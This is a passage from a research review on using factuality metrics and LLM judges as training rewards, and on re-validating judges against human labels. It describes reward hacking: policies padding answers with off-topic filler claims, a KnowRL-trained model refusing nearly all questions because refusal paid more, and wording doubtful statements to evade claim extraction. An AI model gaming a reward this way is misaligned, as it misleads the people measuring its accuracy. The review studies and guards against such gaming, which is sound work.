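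If the 100 rated summaries are typical of the test set, these figures also bound the judge's error rates. People rejected at least 57% of the summaries the judge accepted before training, and between 40% and 46% afterwards. The false-accept rate, the share of bad summaries that the judge accepted, went from at most 88% to at least 88%. The summaries therefore became much more accurate, while the judge became no better, and possibly worse, at catching the remaining errors. Validating the judge on the trained model's output would have made it look nearly useless, even though it had just worked well as a reward.

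By majority vote, raters found 39 of the best model's 100 summaries unsupported. In 28 of these, the fault was a small addition such as a name, number, place or job. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, though the article never gave his job. The judge had accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it used background knowledge as well as the article. Roit and colleagues note that a policy cannot learn to avoid errors that the reward does not detect.

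The researchers also looked at 60 cases, from the run with α at 0.2, where a summary's verdict changed during training. In 27, the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. Omission and vagueness lowered helpfulness in long answers, but here raters thought the summaries captured the main idea more often. A one-sentence summary has little room for detail, and the base model had been inventing much of the detail it included. It learned to do this from training data in which the "summary" is the article's opening sentence and often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article. People found only 23.6% of those reference summaries fully supported.

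Model size affected how much training changed summary length. Among policies with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters, the smallest learned to write summaries half as long as the references, while the two larger policies changed the length of their summaries only slightly.

### When people's preferences fell

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then used reinforcement learning to optimize policies against it at a range of strengths, and had people judge the resulting summaries. With moderate optimization, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation.

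To test for overoptimization, the researchers trained several policies against an earlier reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with human-written references. They preferred the policies' summaries more often after light optimization, but less often as optimization continued, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. Under the heaviest optimization, its predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences. The researchers describe the summaries from an over-optimized policy, at a KL divergence of about 250, as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

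They also used each of several metrics to pick the best of up to 2,048 samples. Selection by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, stopped improving the summaries sooner than selection by the reward models, and its best result was much worse. How much optimization is safe therefore depends on the metric as well as the method.

None of these measures was a factuality metric, and the labelers chose summaries on overall quality. In one comparison, a post described a bride's anxiety about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary misstated her worry but covered more of the post, while the other was entirely accurate but missed the point. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. People's preference for the summaries and the summaries' accuracy can each fall without the other falling.

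Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, found that using a metric to choose among translations can lower quality, even without training. A translation system produced up to 200 candidates for each sentence, and the metric COMET-QE was used to pick one. COMET-QE predicts human quality ratings from the source sentence and the translation, without a reference translation. The baseline was the system's usual output. Professional translators rated translations of 300 source sentences per language pair from 1 to 5, where 5 means the translation is natural and keeps the full meaning.

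The table compares these ratings with COMET, a closely related metric that does use a reference. The "tuned mix" picks translations by a weighted combination of four metrics and the probability the system itself assigns to each one, with weights chosen to maximize COMET.

| System | Baseline: COMET | People | COMET-QE picks: COMET | People | Tuned mix picks: COMET | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
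| English–German, large | 0.580 | 4.28 | 0.601 | 4.19 | 0.628 | 4.33 |
| English–Russian, large | 0.536 | 3.62 | 0.621 | 3.25 | 0.644 | 3.65 |
| English–German, small | 0.303 | 3.68 | 0.407 | 3.67 | 0.472 | 3.90 |
| English–French, small | 0.481 | 3.92 | 0.555 | 3.63 | 0.639 | 4.05 |

When COMET-QE was used to pick the translation, COMET scores rose and human ratings fell in all four settings, though in one the ratings fell by only 0.01. Poor candidates might explain some of the drops, because the large systems' candidates were random samples, while their baseline came from a search for probable translations. But using the tuned mix to pick from the same kind of candidates beat the baseline in every setting, significantly for the two small systems, so the candidates included better translations that were missed when COMET-QE was used alone.

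Other annotators then marked individual errors in the large systems' translations. Selecting translations by COMET-QE raised the number of major errors from 139 to 204 in German and the number of critical errors from 49 to 80 in Russian. For the large systems, selecting the best of 200 candidates implies a KL divergence of at most 4.3 from the candidate distribution, so a metric with a good record on ordinary translations failed under quite limited optimization. COMET would have been a poor cross-check because it is so similar to COMET-QE.

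### Measuring agreement again after optimization

A fall in people's ratings is evidence about the policy, but to find out whether the metric has become less accurate, researchers have to compare its scores with people's judgments of the trained policy's text. Stiennon and colleagues did this with pairs of summaries from the same policy, the comparison that matters for training. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which labelers agreed with each measure, for 6.7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning.

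| Compared with labelers | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Other labelers | 70.8 | 60.4 |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7 | 62.3 |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 67.5 | 57.4 |
| ROUGE | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9 | 55.8 |

The larger reward model's agreement with labelers fell by seven points, but labelers also agreed less with each other, probably because the trained policy's summaries were closer in quality and so harder to rank. The reward model still matched a labeler about as often as another labeler did. ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell to chance, even though nobody had trained the policy against it. Developers who re-validate a metric need to re-measure agreement between people too, or they may blame the metric for a drop caused by a harder task.

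*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, though it did not train models against any metric. It compares text from a model trained with a privacy guarantee to text from one trained without. Two annotators judged whether the source supported each claim, and they agreed with each other more on the private model's text (Cohen's κ of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on the other model's (0.57). The judge's agreement with the two annotators was much lower on the private model's text (0.23 and 0.34) than on the other model's (0.49 and 0.48). The judge was therefore less accurate on the private model's text, and a difficulty shared by the annotators cannot explain this, because they agreed more on that text.

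The closest check on a claim-based factuality metric comes from *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024). Its system, Ewe, uses VeriScore's extractor and judge as it writes. When the judge finds an error in a sentence, Ewe stores the correct fact and rewrites the sentence. This involves no training, but it still selects for false sentences that the judge misses.

Six annotators labeled sentences from Ewe and from a system that only retrieved documents before writing. VeriScore's agreement with them (κ) was 0.65 for Ewe and 0.61 for the other system. The researchers concluded that using VeriScore during writing had improved factuality. However, the study had only 95 usable labels, or about 48 per system if they were evenly split, so a drop in κ of 0.2 could have gone undetected.

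*TUR-DPO* (2026) found that its automatic judge agreed more with people after training. Two raters judged 200 items per domain, and the rank correlation between the judge and people was 0.57 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.61 for DPO and 0.68 for the paper's own variant of DPO. The raters also agreed more with each other on the trained models' output. These were judgments of general preference, so they are weak evidence about claim checking, but the paper also reports that its automatic judges sometimes rewarded fluent, weakly supported claims that people penalized, especially about rare subjects.

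### How common human checks are

Human ratings of models tuned on factuality rewards are still rare. A non-exhaustive search of papers from January 2025 onwards found very few. The clearest example is Pham and colleagues' blind check of Authored-Sentence Credit. The next section describes an audit of 300 claims. Chen and colleagues wrote that human validation of their reward was too expensive.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took a more typical approach in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*. They trained a judge that explains its verdicts, used it to correct and score a model's answers, and applied DPO. They report that this raised FActScore by 16.9 points for Llama 2 7B Chat and 14.5 for Llama 3 8B Chat. They checked 45 examples of the judge's training data by hand and found nearly all of them accurate, but that isn't evidence about the tuned models'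 answers.

Cost explains only part of this. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid, checking 50 biographies from each of two models would cost about $400. Checking long answers to difficult questions would cost more, but a team that can afford online reinforcement learning could probably afford a check of this size.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Optimized for | Pressure | People judged | Result |
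|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | FActScore | DPO on the base model's answers | Number of facts and errors | Accuracy up 18–26 points |
| Roit and colleagues | Entailment | Reinforcement learning, two KL weights | Support, main idea, concision | All up, most with the weaker penalty |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Learned human preference | Reinforcement learning, many KL weights | Overall preference | Up, then down |
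| Fernandes and colleagues | COMET-QE | Best of up to 200 | Translation quality | Down in all four settings |

Optimization strength alone does not explain these results. Fernandes and colleagues found losses after selection from 200 candidates, while Roit and colleagues found gains after 20,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Divergence figures would not show whether optimization strength accounts for the difference, because they are not comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*.

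A better explanation is how many easily detected errors there were to remove. People rejected almost three quarters of the summaries from Roit and colleagues' base model, often for invented details, so even a lenient metric could reward real improvements for a long time. The large English–German system already averaged 4.28 out of 5, against 4.51 for human translations, so most of the candidates COMET-QE ranked were already good. This explanation is incomplete, because COMET-QE also didn't help the small English–German system, which had more room to improve. But it suggests that a metric that worked well on Llama 1 in 2023 may do worse as the reward for a current model, whose remaining errors are fewer and harder to detect.

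What human checks can find also depends on the questions raters answer. Roit and colleagues' raters could detect filler or missing content, but Tian and colleagues' raters could not have. Raters who only counted facts would have judged Chen and colleagues' precision-only model a success.

Only Stiennon and colleagues optimized until people's ratings fell, which showed where the decline began. Roit and colleagues tested two optimization strengths, and quality was still rising at the stronger one. Tian and colleagues tested only one strength. These studies therefore give no estimate of how much optimization against claim-based factuality metrics it takes before people see the answers getting worse.

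## Whether reported gains survive a different evaluation

Because human labels are expensive, most studies that train a model against one factuality metric test the result with another automatic metric. This check can detect only the flaws that the two metrics don't share. Suppose training raises a model's score by 20 points, of which 10 come from real gains in factuality, 6 from filler claims and 4 from quirks of the judge, such as leniency toward a certain phrasing. A second metric with a different judge but the same way of counting claims would show a gain of 16 points. The 4-point gap reveals the overfitting to the first judge, but the second metric still counts the 6 points from filler as improvement.

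Tian and colleagues checked their gains with GPT-4 error counts, and Pham and colleagues used held-out judges. Chen and colleagues kept VeriScore's way of counting but changed the models that ran it. But to find a fault that the reward ignores, researchers need a test that measures something the reward doesn't.

### Checks on other qualities

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward, using Qwen3-32B to extract and judge the claims. When they tested the model with GPT-4.1 extracting the claims and GPT-4.1-mini judging them, the average share of unsupported claims still fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, so the gain did not depend solely on the training judge. However, the model lost more than a fifth of its score on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which test general helpfulness.

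Training a model for overall quality can also increase its unsupported claims. The same researchers trained another copy of the model on a language model's rating of overall quality. Its AlpacaEval score barely changed, from 54.7 to 55.0, but its share of unsupported claims rose to 65.4%. Testing it only with a second judge of overall quality would not have revealed this increase.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar result. Training one of its models with a FActScore reward raised precision from 76.0% to 78.0% on LongFact, from 28.6% to 35.1% on Factory, and from 53.2% to 64.7% on LongWiki. But the model won only about 30% of quality comparisons on LongFact and Factory.

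### How often judges disagree

A second judge's results can be hard to interpret even when both judges assess the same thing. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five judges on claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. The claims came from 11 datasets covering summarization, question answering and RAG, one of which the researchers split into four. They compared the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims.

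The two best judges, GPT-4-turbo and the open model Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had nearly equal balanced accuracy, at 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 datasets, they agreed on less than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. On a set of expert questions, GPT-4-turbo passed 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke passed about 53% and caught about 68%.

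These differences distort the error rates that researchers report. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated one system's share of unsupported claims by 12.9 percentage points. When a single unsupported claim made the whole summary count as an error, its largest underestimate was 29.8 points. Two smaller judge models overestimated the error rates on the same data. The size of the mistake also depended on the size of the model that wrote the summary. On summaries of recent news, GPT-4-turbo overstated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models and 0.8 points for large ones.

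Rankings held up somewhat better. On datasets with at least six systems, GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of pairs of systems and Bespoke 20%, either by finding a significant difference where human labels showed none or by missing a real one. No judge reversed a significant difference.

All five judges shared a bias toward wording that matched the source. They tended to reject supported claims that were heavily paraphrased and to accept unsupported claims that copied most of their words from the source. In summarization and long-form question answering, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copied wording. If training makes a model copy more, its remaining errors will be the kind that all these judges tend to miss, so a second judge would confirm a partly false gain. Godbole and Jia conclude that people should validate a metric on claims from both systems before reporting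 that one hallucinates less than the other.

### Mistakes that judges share

More recent models are better judges, but better models also make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key for another inflated the measured accuracy of weaker models, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

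Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this overlap costs a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, was contradicted by it, or neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, then *k* judges carry as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

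independent ones. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. By the same formula, two judges are worth 1.44. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

Using another kind of judge may not help much either. The 2026 comparison *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports in its discussion that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a decision model.

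These results are compatible with the disagreement that Godbole and Jia found. Suppose two judges each err on 30% of claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.39. Both err on the same 17% of claims, so the second judge repeats 57% of the first one's mistakes. These shared mistakes are only 40% of the claims that at least one judge gets wrong, so the two judges still disagree quite often.

### Five methods rebuilt

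The most thorough re-evaluation so far is *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, in which Amatya, Setty and colleagues rebuilt five training methods. Two of them, FLAME and FactAlign, train on answers collected and scored in advance. FLAME, by Lin and colleagues, combines factuality and instruction-following preferences. FactAlign trains on unpaired labels that mark whole answers and single sentences as good or bad.

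The other three use online reinforcement learning. FactGRPO, the researchers' name for Chen and colleagues' method, rewards precision, detail and relevance. KnowRL rewards correct short answers and, to a lesser extent, refusals. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question and adds that estimate to the prompt.

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each result in its original setting. None reproduced completely.

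| Method | Measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography FActScore, gain over ordinary preference tuning | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | AlpacaEval win rate against ordinary preference tuning (%) | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| FactAlign, retrained | F1@100, gain over base model | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | SimpleQA accuracy when answering (%) | 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.7 |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision (%) | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
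| FAITH, without its final stage | Precision, average gain | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FactAlign's released model did better than the researchers' retrained version, which left out the general-purpose data used in the original training. The FactAlign paper had found that the method stops working without that data. The released model beat its base model by 2.7 points on F1@100, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. When the researchers used Wikipedia instead of web search as the evidence, the gain was 3.1 points, so it survived a change in one important part of the metric.

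KnowRL's higher score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, reproduced, but the trained model answered fewer questions correctly than the original. The score is the percentage of correct answers among questions the model did not refuse. Of 500 questions, the original model refused 10.2% and got 9 of the remaining 449 right, for a score of 2.0%. The trained model refused 93.0% and got 2 of the remaining 35 right, for a score of 5.7%.

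The reward helps explain this behavior. A correct answer earns 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1, so if the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns 3*p* − 1 on average. Refusing earns more whenever *p* is below two thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' five training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. The fifth run combined a preliminary fine-tuning stage with the paper's lower learning rate, and refusals stayed near 0.2%.

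### The common benchmark

The researchers then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used VeriScore to evaluate biographies and answers to Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions. They also had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt, and recalculated the scores without credit for irrelevant claims. The columns marked "relevant" show these recalculated scores.

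| Method | Claims per biography | Biographies: precision (%) | Relevant precision (%) | Relevant F1@20 (%) | Alpaca-Fact: precision (%) | Relevant precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
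| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

Only two improvements over the base model were statistically significant, both on biographies after the relevance filter. FAITH, which was trained on short answers to short questions, had the highest precision because it usually answered with a word or two, even when asked for a biography. FactGRPO's F1@20 was 1.7 points above the base model's, but this gain was no longer significant when the researchers changed K from 20 to 23.

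The tests could evidently detect a difference of less than two points on that measure, so they would very likely have detected a gain as large as the 21 points Chen and colleagues reported for biography precision.

No method significantly improved accuracy on short questions. FactGRPO and FAITH lost 18 and 25 points, respectively, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Most of FactGRPO's loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, when accuracy fell from the base model's 41.6% to 23.6%. After reinforcement learning, it was 23.1%.

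### What the filler counts show

The relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for every model that wrote long answers. Filler claims appeared in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies from each method except FAITH, which produced only one.

FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with an early version of the reward said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The precision term gave this answer 0.93, a score that requires at least 13 supported claims. A biography that stayed on its subject and had the base model's usual length and precision would score about 0.34. The relevance term, which was missing from that early run, could add at most 0.1, so the Suarez answer would still have scored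 higher with it included.

This confirms that the reward favors filler, but not that training added any. The filter lowered biography precision by 6.8 points for the base model and 4.1 points for FactGRPO. FactGRPO's biographies contained filler 36% of the time, at the low end of the range. On Alpaca-Fact, the filter removed about 25% of FactGRPO's supported claims and 20% of the base model's, a small difference in the direction expected if training added filler.

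The most likely reason is that FactGRPO's policy barely changed during reinforcement learning. Its average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, while rewards for single batches varied by up to 0.9. A policy has to be optimized much more than this before shortcuts that raise its reward can become common.

### How far the reproduction counts against the methods

Amatya and colleagues document several departures from the original recipes. They trained small add-on adapters on the common benchmark instead of updating all of the model's weights, and ran each method only once. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number. They left out FAITH's final stage, which corrects answers using retrieved documents, because the necessary data were unavailable at the time. FLAME learned from a Llama 2 model's answers, although the method is supposed to use the policy's own. They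 contacted all five original teams, but only FAITH's had replied by the time of writing.

The results are therefore better evidence of how fragile the methods are than of the best they can achieve. *Only Say What You Know* also reran Chen and colleagues' reward as a baseline for its own method. Averaged over five benchmarks, F1@K rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B. It fell slightly for two smaller Qwen3 models, from 60.6 to 59.9 and from 65.6 to 65.2. The reward can raise the metric on some models, but this evaluation also gives full credit for filler, so it does not show how much of the Llama gain is useful.

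### Choices that move the scores more than training does

When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search, scores fell by about 20 points because Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FactGRPO and FLAME also moved from slightly below the base model to above it, significantly so for FactGRPO. A paper that used only one of these sources could therefore report that the two methods did slightly worse than the base model or that they did better, depending on the source.

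The choice of K also had a large effect. When K is a median over the models being compared, adding or removing a model changes every model's score. The same biographies from the base model had an F1@K of 44.2% with K at 5 and 33.1% with K at 29. Two runs of the same evaluation extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers. On TruthfulQA, replacing GPT-4o with an open judge changed up to a third of the grades.

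Large differences were more robust to the choice of judge or evidence source. FactGRPO and FAITH did much worse than the base model on TruthfulQA under both judges, and KnowRL had significantly lower biography precision with both sources of evidence. A reported gain of two or three points could easily depend on that choice.

### An audit of 300 claims

Two of the researchers also checked VeriScore's verdicts by hand. They took 50 claims from each of the six models, balanced between supported and unsupported and between relevant and irrelevant, and labeled them independently without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 78% of support labels. On the 203 claims where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. In one biography of the singer Mindy Smith, for example, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported.

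Most of VeriScore's mistakes were false rejections. The annotators agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If these rates held for all of the base model's biography claims, the model's true precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because claims on which two people agree are probably easier than average. The annotators also had to rely on the search results they were given, so the audit tested the judge but not the quality of the evidence.

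The relevance filter was also too strict. Annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. If the 55% rate applied throughout, irrelevant claims would account for roughly 2 to 8 points of precision, about half of the reduction caused by the filter.

Amatya and colleagues published agreement only for the six models combined, so their results don't show whether VeriScore was less accurate on the trained models' text than on the base model's. The audit was also too small to answer this well. With about 34 agreed claims per model, an agreement rate of 84% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so even a considerable drop after training could have gone unnoticed.

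## How to re-validate a judge on the models trained against it

To re-validate a judge, people label individual claims from several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and researchers calculate the judge's error rates for each checkpoint. This combines two earlier approaches. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* labeled individual claims but pooled them across six models, while FactTune's human check compared a model before and after training but only counted facts and errors.

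### The procedure

1. Fix the judge. Keep the same model version, instructions and claim extractor for every checkpoint, and run all the searches within a few days of each other. Otherwise an update to the search engine could look like a change in the judge's accuracy.
2. Have the base model, at least one intermediate checkpoint and the final model answer the same prompts, none of which appeared in training.
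3. Score all the answers with the metric, then choose the claims that people will label. Claims in one answer tend to be right or wrong together, so it is best to take only one from each answer, as the VeriScore audit did. If their correlation is 0.2, five claims from one answer carry about as much information as 2.8 from separate answers.
4. Shuffle the claims from all checkpoints together, and hide both the checkpoint and the judge's verdict from the annotators.
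5. Label each claim's truth, relevance and specificity separately.
6. Rate coverage on whole answers, using a list of key points that someone wrote before seeing any of them.
7. Compare the extracted claims with the text they came from.
8. Calculate the false-accept and false-reject rates for each checkpoint, with confidence intervals for the rates and for their change since the base model.
9. Repeat all this after any substantial change to the policy, the judge or the reward.

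The VeriScore audit offers a good template for the labels. Its annotators marked a claim as supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it, including names, dates and numbers. They marked it as not supported if the evidence contradicted any part, and used a third label if the evidence was inconclusive. The third label is worth keeping because a judge that accepts an inconclusive claim makes a different mistake from one that accepts a contradicted claim, and a policy might learn to exploit only the first mistake. The annotators also judged relevance as if each claim were true, so the relevance labels did not depend on whether the evidence supported the claim.

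The audit did not cover specificity. A simple specificity scale for a date of birth would go from the exact date to the year, then the decade, then "at some point".

Annotators need two passes to check extraction. In the first pass, they read the extracted claims to find non-claims and duplicates. The audit's data, for example, contains two nearly identical claims that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, and VeriScore counted both as supported. In the second pass, they mark every factual statement in perhaps 30 answers per checkpoint to find what the extractor missed. A false statement that the extractor skips never reaches the judge, so a policy could raise its score by wording doubtful statements in ways that keep them from being extracted, without changing either of the judge's error rates.

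### Why old error rates cannot be reused

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If 60% of a base model's claims are true, its score is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61. The same relationship can be solved for the true share:

true share = (score − *f*) ÷ (*a* − *f*)

Here *a* is the share of true claims the judge accepts, and *f* is its false-accept rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

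After training, the model scores 0.85. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, the formula gives (0.85 − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10), so about 88% of the model's claims are true. If the false-accept rate has changed, the share of true claims could be very different at the same score.

| False-accept rate on the tuned model | True claims | Gain over the base model | Accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
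| 10% | 88% | 28 points | 1% |
| 40% | 82% | 22 points | 9% |
| 70% | 60% | none | 33% |

Only labeled claims from the tuned model can show which row applies. Even if the judge's error rates haven't changed, estimating them from a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. With 100 true and 100 false claims, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 4.5 points around the 88%, however many claims the judge scores.

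The formula also implies that a judge with constant error rates understates gains. The change in score is the change in the true share multiplied by *a* − *f*, which is 0.85 here, so a real gain of 28 points appears as 24. If people find a smaller gain than the metric does, the judge's error rates have changed, the extractor's behavior has changed, or the difference is due to chance.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts with borrowed error rates can make the estimate much worse. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Based on the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49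 points.

This happened because *a* − *f* (Youden's *J*) was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's. Neither model had trained against the judge, so ordinary differences between models were enough to cause this.

Giving each model its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, because the formula divides by *J* and a small *J* magnifies sampling error. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human labels on a model's own answers and uses the judge's scores only to reduce sampling noise. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of a 15-point gap was too large.

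Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates for each model, *J*, and the difference in *J* between models. The difference alone is not enough. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet using shared error rates made a near tie look like a 9-point deficit for Gemma. *J* can also stay the same while the judge becomes more lenient. A judge that accepts all true claims and 15% of false ones has the same *J* as the judge in the example, but using the old error rates would overstate the share of true claims by six points.

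*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a check that needs only 50–200 human labels from each new policy. Researchers first learn how to convert judge scores into human scores on one policy. They then use the labels from each new policy to test whether the converted scores are still right on average. If the scores are off, the researchers either redo the conversion or don't report an absolute score.

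Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5 in place of human raters. The conversion remained accurate for a larger model and for a changed system prompt, but its estimate for a deliberately unhelpful policy was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. None of these policies had been optimized against the judge.

When training has changed the share of claims that are true, this check can be wrong about whether the judge has become worse. In the invented example, 93% of the base model's accepted claims and 8% of its rejected ones are true, so the conversion predicts that 81% of the tuned model's claims are true. If the judge is unchanged, the real figure is 88% and the check fails. If the false-accept rate has risen to 40%, the real figure is 82% and the check will probably pass. The check is a sound test of whether an old conversion still gives the right average, but the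 two error rates are needed to tell whether the judge has become worse.

### Why lower agreement need not mean a worse judge

Many studies summarize validation with Cohen's κ, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement rises when nearly all claims are true, because two people who accept almost everything will usually agree. The judge in the table always rejects 5% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones.

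| | 60% of claims are true | 95% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 93.0% | 94.8% |
| Chance agreement | 52.2% | 86.7% |
| κ | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Accepted claims that are true | 93% | 99% |
| Rejected claims that are false | 92% | 49% |

Raw agreement rises slightly while κ falls from 0.85 to 0.61, even though the judge has not changed. As the last row shows, an audit in which people confirm only half of the judge's rejections would be alarming for the first model but normal for the second. Neither κ nor the share of confirmed verdicts is safe to compare between checkpoints whose accuracy differs.

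Overall agreement also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed with the panel on 24% of science criteria. On 20% of all the science criteria, the judge gave credit that the panel's majority refused, an error that a policy can exploit.

Measured false-accept and false-reject rates depend on the share of true claims only when the human labels contain errors. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of claims at random, and the judge's real false-accept rate is 10% both before and after training. If 60% of the model's claims are true before training, the measured rate would be 16%. If training raises that share to 88%, the measured rate would be 34%, because over a quarter of the claims that annotators called false are really true, and the judge rightly accepts most of them. An auditor who ignored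 the labeling errors would conclude that training had more than doubled the judge's false-accept rate.

A second annotator should check every claim on which the first annotator and the judge disagree. Those claims should be mixed with others on which the two agreed, so that the second annotator cannot guess the verdict.

### How many claims to label

To detect a rise in the false-accept rate from *f*₁ to *f*₂ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many false claims from each model:

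*n* = 7.84 × [*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)] ÷ (*f*₂ − *f*₁)²

For a rise from 10% to 20%, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 200 false claims. Because nobody knows which claims are false before labeling them, finding 200 means labeling a larger random sample. If 40% of the base model's claims are false, that takes about 500 claims. If only 12% of the tuned model's claims are false, it takes nearly 1,700. A model that makes fewer false claims therefore requires more labeling to measure how the judge treats them.

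Choosing claims according to the judge's verdict reduces the labeling needed, because the verdict helps predict which claims are false. The metric has already scored every claim, so researchers know what share the judge accepted and can choose how many accepted and rejected claims to label.

They then have to correct for this selection by weighting each labeled claim in proportion to the number of claims it represents in the full set. Landesberg and Narayan make the same kind of adjustment, dividing by each item's chance of selection.

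The VeriScore audit shows why the weights matter. It sampled equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and people confirmed 97% of the acceptances and 65% of the rejections. Without weighting, those figures imply that VeriScore rejects 27% of true claims and accepts 4% of false ones. But VeriScore accepted only about 43% of the base model's biography claims. Weighting the sample to match raises the estimated share of true claims rejected to 32% for that model and lowers the share of false claims accepted to 3%. These estimates are rough because the confirmation rates come from all six models together.

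The next table gives the number of labels needed when 12% of a tuned model's claims are false and the judge accepts 20% of those false claims. The middle column shows how many labels give the same precision as 200 false claims found by random sampling. The last column shows how many are needed to estimate the share of claims that are true to within three percentage points.

| How researchers choose claims | Labels for the false-accept rate | Labels for the true share |
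|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,670 | 450 |
| By the judge's verdict | 1,390 | 180 |
| By the verdict and a second judge | 910 | 130 |

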